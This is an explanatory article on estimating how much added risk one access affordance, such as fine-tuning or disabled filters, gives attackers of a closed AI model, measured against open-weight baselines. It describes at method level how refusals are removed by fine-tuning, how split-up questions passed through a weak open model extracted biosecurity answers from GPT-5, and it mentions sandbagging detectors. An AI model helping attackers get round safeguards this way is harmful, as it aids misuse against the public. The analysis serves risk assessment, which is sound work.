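# Estimating the marginal uplift of a single model access affordance

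## Access affordances and the question of added risk

An access affordance is a specific thing that an AI developer lets someone do with a model beyond what ordinary users may do, such as reading its token probabilities or training it further on their own data. Safety researchers and outside auditors ask for such permissions because ordinary use reveals too little of a model to test it properly. Developers hesitate because an attacker could use the same permissions to cause harm. The marginal uplift of an affordance is the increase in an attacker's expected success or harm from adding that affordance while everything else stays the same. Estimating it requires working out what the attacker could have done without the affordance, especially with models that are free to download.

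### How people reach a closed model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own hardware and change them. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. People use it through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. The developer adds safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters (or classifiers) that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checks on accounts.

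Ordinary API access shows little beyond the answer. Current models reason at length before they reply, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, nothing readable. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, its customers can also request a summary but never see the raw reasoning tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Token probabilities are often unavailable too. In a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quoted the OpenAI API's error message for several GPT-5 models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 still returned some probabilities.

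What counts as ordinary access also changes over time. OpenAI used to let customers fine-tune some of its models, that is, train them further on the customers' own examples, without special approval. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of features being retired, the company closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs either. If OpenAI then offered fine-tuning to a few chosen researchers, a former standard product would become an affordance. An estimate of uplift therefore needs a date and a description of the ordinary access it starts from.

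### What a developer can add

The idea of opening a closed model by degrees is several years old. Toby Shevlane, in *Structured access* (2022), suggested that developers keep models in the cloud and grant deeper access to approved researchers, who would agree not to share information that helps others rebuild the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, catalogue most of what a developer could now grant. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute, add tools and infrastructure. The main items are these:

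- Token probabilities. At each step a model computes a probability for every token it might produce next, and an ordinary user sees only the token that comes out. With the probabilities (usually given as logarithms, hence "log-probabilities") a researcher can estimate directly how likely a dangerous answer is, instead of asking the same question many times and counting.
- Raw reasoning text. An evaluator who can read it has a better chance of telling a refusal from a real lack of ability.
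- Fine-tuning. Researchers use it to bring out behaviour that prompts alone do not, which gives a firmer upper bound on what the model can do.
- Reading internals. Activations are the values a network computes on the way from input to output, and with them a researcher can build detectors for deception or for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).
- Changing internals. A user may alter activations or weights directly, or choose the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. Tests of this kind can uncover capabilities that prompting misses entirely.
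- Filters switched off. The developer disables the classifiers, or supplies a "helpful-only" model, a version that never had harmlessness training. Evaluators can then measure what the model offers someone who has got past the safeguards, and how much protection the safeguards give.
- Tools. Code execution, network connections and the software around a model (its scaffold) let evaluators test it on whole tasks, which matters because a change of scaffold can shift performance a good deal while the model stays the same.
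- Higher rate limits. With the usual cap on requests an evaluator may not collect enough runs for a statistically significant result.

Researchers commonly sort these permissions by how much of the model they expose. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), took three terms from software testing. With black-box access, a user sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as activations or sampling probabilities, and Casper and colleagues note that it has "many corresponding shades of grey". White-box access is full access, including to the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

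### Why an access level is a bundle

Charnock and colleagues used this vocabulary to define three access levels. They wanted to give evaluators and companies a common language and to match what the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls "appropriate" access. Each level combines permissions on the model, information about it, and time to work.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
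|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus unfiltered fine-tuning on the user's own data, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities, and the classifiers' responses | Substantial, such as sampling settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
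| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus full activations, gradients (the signals that steer training) and logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and full access to the classifiers | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They judge that AL2 is feasible for frontier companies today, since it is "unlikely to pose significant security risks" and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks. That may well be right, but it is a single judgment about several quite different affordances. Log-probabilities can let a user work out details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its internal layers, but they do little for someone who wants the model's help with an attack. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can weaken the model's refusals.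 If they had judged AL2 too risky, a developer could not have told from that judgment whether withdrawing fine-tuning would fix the problem or whether the log-probabilities were the cause.

The levels are also ordered by depth of access, which need not match how dangerous the access is. Helpful-only models and disabled filters are in AL1, the lowest level, because a tester can use both without seeing anything inside the model. Yet Charnock and colleagues' example of an evaluator misusing access is a malicious one who gets help with a cyberattack from a helpful-only model. For that kind of harm, an item in AL1 may well be more dangerous than log-probabilities in AL2.

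The step from AL1 to AL2 is also a poor guide to how much misuse potential fine-tuning adds when a developer grants it alone, because the levels are cumulative. A tester at AL2 already has everything in AL1, including a model without refusals and the ability to turn off the filters. Fine-tuning adds comparatively little for this tester, since much of what an attacker would want to train away is already gone. It could add far more for someone who otherwise has only an ordinary account.

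The labels also change meaning from one document to the next. Hurel and colleagues, who also rate types of access against security risks in an Access–Risk Matrix, adopted the three levels four months later but put raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2, whereas the original puts both in AL1. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* classifies fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box.

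The levels are still useful for describing what access an evaluator received. Charnock and colleagues present the taxonomy as a menu and say that companies need not grant the same level on every dimension. Researchers' needs also favor considering each type of access separately. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers, and found that the access people need varies greatly with their research area. For example, a group that needs only log-probabilities gains nothing from a rating that includes the risk of fine-tuning.

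### Misuse risk and security risk

Misuse risk is the risk that the model helps someone do harm, for instance by writing working malicious code. Security risk is the risk that someone steals the model, copies it or learns confidential details about it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unanswered research questions, lists separate questions about how forms of access affect misuse and how they affect theft or duplication. Charnock and colleagues treat both risks under the heading "Security risks", so it is hard to tell how far they meant their verdict on AL2 to cover misuse.

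Access affordances differ in the kinds of risk they add. Offering a helpful-only model through an API directly raises the risk of misuse but reveals little about how the model works. Higher rate limits mostly increase the risk of theft. In 2022, Shevlane proposed query quotas to deter people from training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a practice now known as distillation.

Distillation is also the clearest case of a security loss that turns into a misuse risk. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page on a change to its API, describes distillation campaigns that run through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but a user who edited the earlier part of a conversation could get the model to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The API now rejects such edits on its newest models, and on several others for accounts created since August 31, 2026,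 unless the customer agrees to have the reasoning dropped from the request. Anthropic argues that a system trained on stolen reasoning can gain capabilities it would otherwise lack, without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. The company also has an obvious commercial interest in stopping copies, and the page doesn't estimate how much harm they would do. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it affects how one should count the added risk. Closing the account of a grantee, the person or organisation that holds the affordance, does not recall a copy, which whoever has it can use for anything.

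Theft of a model or secret counts toward marginal uplift, as defined here, only to the extent that it makes some attacker more likely to succeed, so theft that only costs the developer money is excluded.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a closed model and it then answers a dangerous question correctly. That result is evidence about absolute risk, the total harm someone could do with the model. Marginal risk is the harm beyond what people could do without it. If a downloadable model gives the same answer after the same fine-tuning, the closed model's answer adds almost no marginal risk.

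The distinction entered AI policy largely through the debate on open-weight releases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a six-point framework for assessing a type of misuse. Among other things, an analyst must establish how much risk already exists and which defences are in place before assessing the evidence for marginal risk. Sometimes an open model merely duplicates an existing risk, or current measures, such as protections in email services and operating systems, already address the new one.

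The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) endorses the same comparison with existing tools and models, but reports that most evaluations still fail to make it systematically. It also warns against making the comparison only once, on release day. It uses DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, to illustrate that better reasoning makes misuse more practical when a model remains easy to jailbreak (to talk out of its refusals), and that fine-tuning by later users can erode the protections further. It recommends deciding in advance which events should trigger a new comparison.

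Estimating the risk added by an affordance, as with an open release, means subtracting the risk that would exist without it, though an affordance is a smaller change. An open release is permanent and reaches everyone, whereas the developer can identify, count and cut off the people who receive an affordance. The estimate for an affordance therefore depends much more on who those people are and what they could already do.

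### An invented example: 50 research groups

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A developer sells API access to a closed model that ordinary customers cannot fine-tune. It is considering offering a fine-tuning interface to 50 vetted research groups. Each group would upload its own training examples, the developer's servers would train a private copy of the model on them, and the group would query that copy through the API. The weights would never leave the servers. Otherwise, the groups would have the same access as ordinary customers, with the usual filters and no access to raw reasoning or log-probabilities.

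Permission to fine-tune the model would let groups test, for instance, how much harmful training data it takes to wear down the model's refusals, which the developer would like to know too. The danger is that someone inside one of the groups, or someone who gets hold of its login, trains a copy to help with an attack. The developer needs to know how much risk this one permission adds. Calling the plan "grey-box access" doesn't answer that, and neither does showing that a fine-tuned copy can produce something harmful, because the attacker might have got the same thing from an open-weight model.

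## What marginal uplift is, as a quantity

Let S stand for the permissions that attackers can already use, and let H(S) be the harm to expect from them over a year if they choose the best route open to them. The marginal uplift of an affordance a is the difference that adding it makes:

U(a | S) = H(S + a) − H(S)

A route is any way of carrying out the attack. It might use the closed model through an ordinary account, a modified open-weight model, no AI at all, or a combination of these. The attacker chooses a route again once the developer has granted a, so the two terms can describe quite different attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with an open-weight model and 4.5% of the time with ordinary access to a closed one, and affordance A raises the closed model's figure to 15%. A test on the closed model alone would show a gain of 10.5 percentage points. The uplift is only 5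 points, because without A the attacker would have used the open-weight model.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which works through a hypothetical assistant that could help novices make a dangerous pathogen, defines uplift in much the same way, as the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it. The uplift from a single affordance can differ widely from that figure, because removing an affordance takes away only one permission and leaves the rest of the assistant in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies also share no common baseline, and according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, they are inconsistent about whether theirs includes the AI models already available.

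### Four factors of expected harm

For a group of similar attackers, expected harm is a product of four factors:

H = N × k × p × D

N is the number of attackers, k the number of attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the harm from a success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this breakdown to build nine models of cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) keeps N and k separate, rather than merging them into a single count of attacks, because AI can affect them differently. It can raise N by giving more people a reason to attack, and k by letting each attacker work faster. If attackers differ a lot, one should calculate H for each type and add the results. Skilled attackers may also make more attempts and do more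 damage when they succeed, in which case multiplying overall averages would underestimate H.

Different affordances act on different factors. Fine-tuning and disabled filters mainly raise p because they give the attacker better or franker answers. Higher rate limits and tools that automate the work mainly raise k. Any affordance that makes an attack easier may raise N by drawing in people who otherwise wouldn't have tried, though N also depends on who can get the affordance. D rises if the attacker can go after larger victims. The cyber models showed no clear sign of this for ransomware and gave mixed results for attacks on critical infrastructure.

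The chance of success, p, can be broken down by stage. An intruder may have to get into a network, gain higher privileges, move to other machines and then do the damage, and failing at any stage ends the attack. So p is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the intruder passed the earlier ones. If only one attempt in ten gets into the network, an affordance that makes the malware flawless cannot raise p above 10%.

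An estimate that holds some factors fixed will miss the effect of affordances that change those factors. The pathogen safety case fixes the number of attempts per year and the damage per success, and lets the assistant change only how likely an attempt is to succeed for the time put in. By its own account, some of its assumptions are false, though all can be made conservative. Fixing those two factors is a reasonable simplification for a rare and laborious attack. But the same method would estimate an uplift near zero from higher rate limits for a phishing campaign, even if the attacker could now send ten times as many messages.

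The evidence on which factor matters most is weak. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues found that no single factor drove the increase in risk across all nine scenarios, and that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Most of the underlying estimates came from a language model role-playing as various security experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their baseline is an attacker who makes little or no use of AI, so the results describe the uplift of AI as a whole.

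Only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, allowed a comparison between the simulated experts and nine human ones. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%, and the humans' estimate of the rise in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it suggests that a good estimate of p is not enough to determine the expected harm.

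### Percentage points, ratios, time and harm

The same affordance can look alarming or trivial depending on the unit used to state its uplift. The figures below are invented and assume 100 attempts a year, both with and without the affordance.

| Chance of success | Ratio | Percentage points | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 | $1 million | $90,000 |
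| 20% to 30% | 1.5 | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 | $10 billion | $900 million |

In the first two rows, the 50% increase adds over a hundred times as much harm as the tenfold increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, and points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* compares ten risk factors for stroke. Cardiac disease has the highest relative risk of the ten, but fewer than 5% of people have it, and it ranks seventh in the number of strokes it accounts for.

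Percentage points can also mislead. The first and last rows of the table both show 0.09 percentage points, but the added harm differs by a factor of 10,000.

Ratios are still convenient for calculation, because the ratios of the four factors multiply. If an affordance multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 and doubles the number of attempts, expected harm triples. Converting that ratio to a difference requires knowing the harm expected without the affordance, so a ratio published without its baseline doesn't show how much harm the affordance adds. Ratios are also unusable for an attacker who had no chance of success before, since any improvement on zero is an infinite ratio.

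Time or money saved is often the easiest thing to measure. In the pathogen safety case, an attacker needs a certain number of answers from the model, and getting around safeguards takes extra time. Suppose the answers take 20 days without safeguards and 60 with them, so switching the safeguards off saves 40 days. If an attacker would give up after 30 days, the attack happens only with the safeguards off. Someone prepared to spend 90 days gets the answers either way, but safeguards delay them. Converting the time saved into expected harm therefore requires an estimate of how long attackers persist.

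According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's framework sets two of its danger thresholds at "material uplift" without defining how much is material. The same test result could meet or miss such a threshold, depending on the unit used to measure uplift.

For the 50 research groups, the most useful unit is expected harm per year, reported with the change in each factor. Suppose the attack is a network intrusion that, if successful, costs its victim $2 million (an invented figure) with or without fine-tuning. Each percentage point that fine-tuning adds to the chance of success then adds $20,000 of expected harm per attempt.

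### Why the order of grants matters

The definition includes S because the value of an affordance to an attacker can vary greatly depending on what else the attacker has. The invented attack from earlier succeeds 10% of the time with neither affordance A nor B, 15% with only A, 12% with only B, and 40% with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 5 points | 25 points | 30 points |
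| B first, then A | 28 points | 2 points | 30 points |
| Average | 16.5 points | 13.5 points | 30 points |

Two effects that simply multiply can produce these numbers. On the closed model alone, A multiplies the chance of success by about 3.3 (from 4.5% to 15%) and B by about 2.7 (from 4.5% to 12%), so both together would give 40%. The first grant looks small because most of its effect only brings the closed model up to the 10% that the open-weight model already offered. By the second grant, the closed model is already the attacker's best route, so the whole effect counts as uplift. In practice, A might be fine-tuning that weakens refusals and B the removal of an output filter, with each leaving the other barrier in place.

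Affordances can also overlap, as fine-tuning and a helpful-only model do. Epidemiologists face this problem when they divide a disease among its causes. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) defines the effect of removing one risk factor after others have been removed. This matches the definition of U(a | S), except that it removes a factor instead of adding one and divides the result by the total amount of disease. Lower blood pressure prevents fewer strokes in a population that already eats well, partly because the better diet has prevented some of them.

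How strongly two factors combine has to be measured. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes a 1979 study of American insulation workers in which smoking raised the risk of lung cancer about 10-fold, asbestos about 5-fold, and the two together about 50-fold. A later meta-analysis, *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, found a much weaker interaction. In its cohort studies, smoking raised the risk 6.4-fold and asbestos 2.7-fold, but both together raised it only 8.9-fold, slightly more than adding the separate increases would give. So testers who have measured two affordances separately need to test them together as well, rather than assume that they can add or multiply the results.

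A developer that grants permissions one at a time needs the order-specific figure. If it has already granted B, granting A will add 28 points, and the average of 16.5 would understate that by 11.5. If it has granted neither, the average would overstate the effect of granting A by the same amount. The same applies to withdrawal. When people have both permissions, withdrawing A removes 28 points, withdrawing B removes 25, and withdrawing both removes 30, not the sum of 53.

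With order-specific figures, a series of small steps can pass unnoticed. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which companies repeatedly accept small increases in risk. A developer that approves any affordance adding less than 3 points could approve ten that add 2 points each and end up 20 points above where it began, so developers should also keep a running total, measured from a fixed set of permissions.

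### What the average is good for

The average over all orders is called the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. To compute it for affordance a, one lists every order in which a developer could grant the n affordances, finds how much a adds when its turn comes in each order, and takes the mean over all n! orders. The shares always add up to the total uplift, and two affordances that contribute equally get equal shares.

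This makes the average suitable for dividing up a total that already exists. A developer that has granted A and B together and wants to split the cost of monitoring them in proportion to risk could charge 55% to A and 45% to B. The average is a poor guide to what would happen if the developer changed one permission. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* gives an extreme example, a model of 11 barriers to getting an automated decision corrected. Removing one barrier does almost nothing while the others remain, yet the largest Shapley share is 11%. The paper treats the shares as an allocation under the model, not as a causal claim.

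The average also takes more work, because the eight kinds of affordance listed earlier have 40,320 possible orders. Ferguson and colleagues face the same problem and sample at least 1,000 orders at random. Sampling reduces computation but not the number of experiments, since the eight affordances form 256 combinations and each could need its own test. A decision about one affordance requires testing only two combinations, S and S + a.

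### Zero and negative uplift

Uplift is zero when the attacker has a route at least as good without the affordance. In the invented attack, an affordance that raised the closed model from 4.5% to 9% would double its usefulness but provide no uplift, because the open-weight model still gives 10%. This holds only if the other route is also as cheap and quick. Otherwise, the affordance may increase the number of attempts without changing each attempt's chance of success. The closed model must also add nothing when used alongside the open one. Williams and colleagues warn that two models with slightly different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone.

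Negative uplift is harder to get, because a well-informed attacker can ignore a new option and so should not do worse for having it. Uplift can be negative if the attacker misjudges the option. Suppose the chance of success is 10% with the open-weight model and would be 15% with fine-tuning, but the developer inspects the training data and stops 40% of fine-tuning attacks in time. The real chance with fine-tuning is then 9%. An attacker who knows about the inspection stays with the open-weight model, so uplift is zero, while one who doesn't know switches to fine-tuning, so uplift is −1 percentage point. If the developer also reports the case to the police, the attacker may make no further attempts. A developer shouldn't count on negative uplift, since more capable attackers are also more likely to find out how closely it monitors the affordance.

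Bad advice can also make uplift negative. In two of the nine cyber models, those for espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, AI at the level of late 2025 lowered the expected harm. The simulated experts said the tools would create friction and might mislead their users. But Murray and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the method. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline estimates, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average. A negative estimate may therefore come from a difference in how uncertainty was handled in the estimates with and without AI, and an analyst should rule that out before concluding that an affordance makes attackers less dangerous.

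## The baseline: what an attacker could already do with open models

In the running example, the attacker's network intrusion succeeds 10% of the time with default access to the developer's closed model, 30% with a fine-tuned open-weight model, and 42% with the fine-tuning interface. (All figures in the example are invented.) The interface adds 32 percentage points over default access, or $640,000 of expected harm per attempt, and 12 points over the open-weight model, or $240,000. Which figure to use depends on the counterfactual baseline, which is what the attacker would do and achieve if the developer did not grant the interface. More testing of the interface can't settle this, since both figures are calculated from the same 42%.

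### Candidate baselines

Developers and researchers use several baselines. The table adds invented figures for three more of them.

| Without the interface, the attacker has | Chance of success | Uplift from the interface |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 38 points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 6% | 36 points |
| Default access to the developer's closed model | 10% | 32 points |
| Default access to a competitor's closed model | 14% | 28 points |
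| The best open alternative, fine-tuned | 30% | 12 points |

A no-AI baseline can be estimated partly from historical data. In their general method, Murray and colleagues first estimate every factor for a world without language models, using historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and ask experts to review each scenario. Their cyber models use the same kind of baseline, which suits an estimate of the uplift from AI as a whole. For a single permission, it gives too high a figure, because the figure includes help that attackers can get from any other model. The data will also become outdated, since records of recent attacks increasingly reflect attackers' use of AI.

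According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of chemical, biological and cyber uplift typically compare a model with internet search, explicitly or not, although a comparison with other available language models could be more informative about the marginal risk of a release.

Some developers measure uplift against the technology available at a fixed past date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures the help a model gives novices with known biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. The two-year difference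 matters because the 2023 baseline includes GPT-4, while the 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT. A model as useful as GPT-4 would provide no uplift over Anthropic's baseline but might provide some over OpenAI's.

Fixing the baseline at one date makes estimates comparable from year to year. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, points out that a developer that holds to an old standard may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

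Default access to the developer's own model is the easiest baseline to measure, since the developer controls both sides of the comparison. But this baseline overstates the uplift for an attacker who has a better option elsewhere.

A competitor's closed model may be the attacker's better option, but it is an unreliable baseline. Williams and colleagues note that a company can't easily tell how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work, partly because rivals keep some safeguards confidential. The competitor can also add filters, ban accounts or withdraw a feature. For example, OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning, which removes an alternative that someone estimating uplift a year earlier might have counted.

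The best open alternative is the openly available model most useful for the attacker's task, modified as the attacker would modify it. A developer can download and test it, and nobody can take it back from those who have it. It should be the main baseline for most affordances, because marginal uplift is how much the affordance adds over the attacker's best existing route. If a closed model or a method without AI works better for some task, that should be the baseline instead.

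### Finding the best open alternative

The tester should choose an open-weight model for the attacker's task rather than take the top of a general ranking, because the best model for writing phishing emails may not be the best for finding flaws in network software. Even a benchmark on the right subject can mislead. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on several sets of biology questions. Scores on the paper's new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure of general ability in biology. For WMDP, an existing set of questions on hazardous knowledge, the correlation was only 0.11. Part of this difference comes from the paper's method, which kept only new questions that strong models agreed on and weak models usually got wrong. Still, a tester who chose the open model by its WMDP score could easily choose the wrong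 one.

It is safer to try several open-weight models on the task itself and keep the most successful. That model's score will be partly due to luck, so the tester should run it again on fresh tasks and use the new score as the baseline.

The open model also needs equal elicitation, meaning the same effort to get its best performance. Suppose the developer's engineers spend six weeks preparing the closed model for the intrusion and an afternoon on the open one, which then succeeds 20% of the time instead of 30%. The estimated uplift rises from 12 points to 22 because the engineers spent less time on the open model. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. That is sensible for one model, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the uplift in either direction. The true uplift would be 5 points if attackers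 could get 40% from the open model and 45% from the closed one, or 24 points if they could get 31% and 55%.

A developer that wants to grant an affordance has a reason to conclude that open alternatives are strong, since that makes the uplift look smaller. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate a rival's model, especially if they rely on the rival's published claims, and use that estimate to justify weaker safeguards. They point out that even assessing one's own model is hard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had established whether the model needed them. A developer can at least test an open-weight model itself and let an outside party repeat the tests.

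Next, the tester should remove the model's refusals. An attacker can do this easily, so the refusal rate of the original download is a poor measure of the baseline. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can prompt the model itself to write them. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge have been little more robust, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods. The framework also cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. Testing open models as released would therefore underestimate the baseline most for the largest ones.

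Removing refusals cannot give a model knowledge it never acquired. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, and the framework describes this as one of the most durable defences. An attacker can partly get around the filtering by giving the model documents or a search tool. An older model trained on unfiltered data may be more useful for a particular attack than a newer, generally stronger one, so testers should include some older models.

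How far the tester should modify the open model depends on the attacker. Few people can retrain a very large model, and even running one takes substantial computing power. But an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model if a more skilled group has already published a version without safeguards. The tester should look for published versions before ruling them out for a particular attacker.

### Open and closed models used together

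An attacker with an ordinary account can also combine the closed model with an open one. Brown and colleagues study an attacker who has a weak model that answers anything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker splits a harmful task into questions that look harmless, puts them to the strong model, and has the weak model assemble the answers. Brown and colleagues credit this strategy to Jones and colleagues (2024). For a set of harmful tasks T, they define misuse uplift as

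Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks completed correctly when the attacker uses the strong model, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes by itself.

The test used 50 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and allowed up to 12 calls to the strong model for each question. When asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the questions, mainly because it refused the rest. When the attacker split the questions up, the figure rose to 45.3%, and to 50.6% after training the model that did the splitting. The corresponding figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 3.0%, 41.6% and 46.0%. So refusing nearly all direct questions did not stop either model from helping. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did little better than guessing on its own.

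These results don't show that closed models gave attackers something new. Brown and colleagues found a large gain over a small open model, and report similar gains when the attacker used other leading open-weight models. But they kept only questions on which three strong models agreed, and counted the agreed answers as right. Two of those three models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are open-weight, so an attacker who downloaded either one would have had almost every answer to these questions without using GPT-5. Combining an open model with a closed one would matter for tasks that the best open model cannot do alone.

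For such tasks, a tester should include the combination of the open-weight model and default access in the baseline, since attackers can already use it. If that combination raised the chance of success to 36% in the running example, the interface would add 6 points, not 12. The tester must also let the attacker combine the interface with the open model, or the test will understate the interface's uplift. The rest of the example assumes that neither combination does better than its stronger part, so the figures stay at 30% and 42%.

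Brown and colleagues also propose a defence that monitors each user's questions over time instead of judging them one by one. If it worked, it would make the combination less useful and could lower the baseline. The estimated uplift of the interface would then rise, even though total harm had fallen or stayed the same.

### What attackers would actually use

The best open alternative shows what a well-informed attacker could do, and some attackers will do worse. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for a company to weaken its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse, provided the two models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may use the best-known model,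 and switching from a closed model to an open one can be relatively hard because the attacker has to run it.

Suppose a quarter of the attackers in the running example would never find the open-weight model or manage to run it. Without the interface, they would stay with default access and succeed 10% of the time, while the others would succeed 30% of the time. The average baseline is then 25%, and the interface adds 17 points instead of 12. This assumes all the attackers could use the interface equally well, which is doubtful, since someone who cannot fine-tune an open model may not know how to choose training examples either.

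The 12-point figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess for a mixed group of attackers. An analyst who uses a lower baseline, and so reports a higher uplift, needs evidence about what attackers know and can do. Without that evidence, the most useful report would give both the uplift over the best open alternative (12 points) and the uplift over default access (32 points). These figures mark the range for attackers who would otherwise use one or the other.

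### Why an estimate expires

The gap between open and closed models is often expressed as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching some score and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag for the intrusion task were a year and the closed model stayed the same, the interface's 12 points would disappear within a year of the closed model first reaching 42%. If an open-weight model reached 36% before then, the 12 points would fall to 6.

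The open model's lag on a general benchmark is a weak guide to its lag on the attacker's task, which may be longer or shorter. Fine-tuning may also help one model more than the other. A lag in months doesn't translate directly into percentage points either. A six-month lag might mean a gap of 2 points on a task that both models do well and 20 points on one that only the newest models can do.

The developer can also make an estimate out of date by putting a new model behind the same interface. If the new model raises the attacker's chance of success to 55% while the open alternative reaches 36%, uplift grows from 12 points to 19. An approval based on the old estimate would then cover a larger risk than the one assessed.

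The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests after any material change in a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. For the open-model baseline, the date a model's weights become available matters more than the date it is announced. The framework describes how GLM-5.3, a model from its co-author Z.AI, went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and an API, and only later became available for download. Until then, it would not have counted as an open alternative for most attackers.

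Open releases can't be undone, so the set of open alternatives only grows. An attacker's chance of success with any of them can still fall if defenders fix the software flaws that the attack exploits. Those fixes would also change the chance of success with the interface, though not necessarily by the same amount. An estimate therefore needs to state its date, the models it compared and the defences it assumed. The available models and defences can change, which is one reason for an access policy to give its estimates an expiry date.

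### What company frameworks compare against

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they plan to use. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table uses the versions of these six that Williams and colleagues reviewed, except for Anthropic, where it uses later texts.

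| Company | Version | Comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Models of 2023 for one weapons threshold; other developers' conduct for industry-wide measures | Some commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that relevant rivals act likewise |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on certain conditions |
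| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels |
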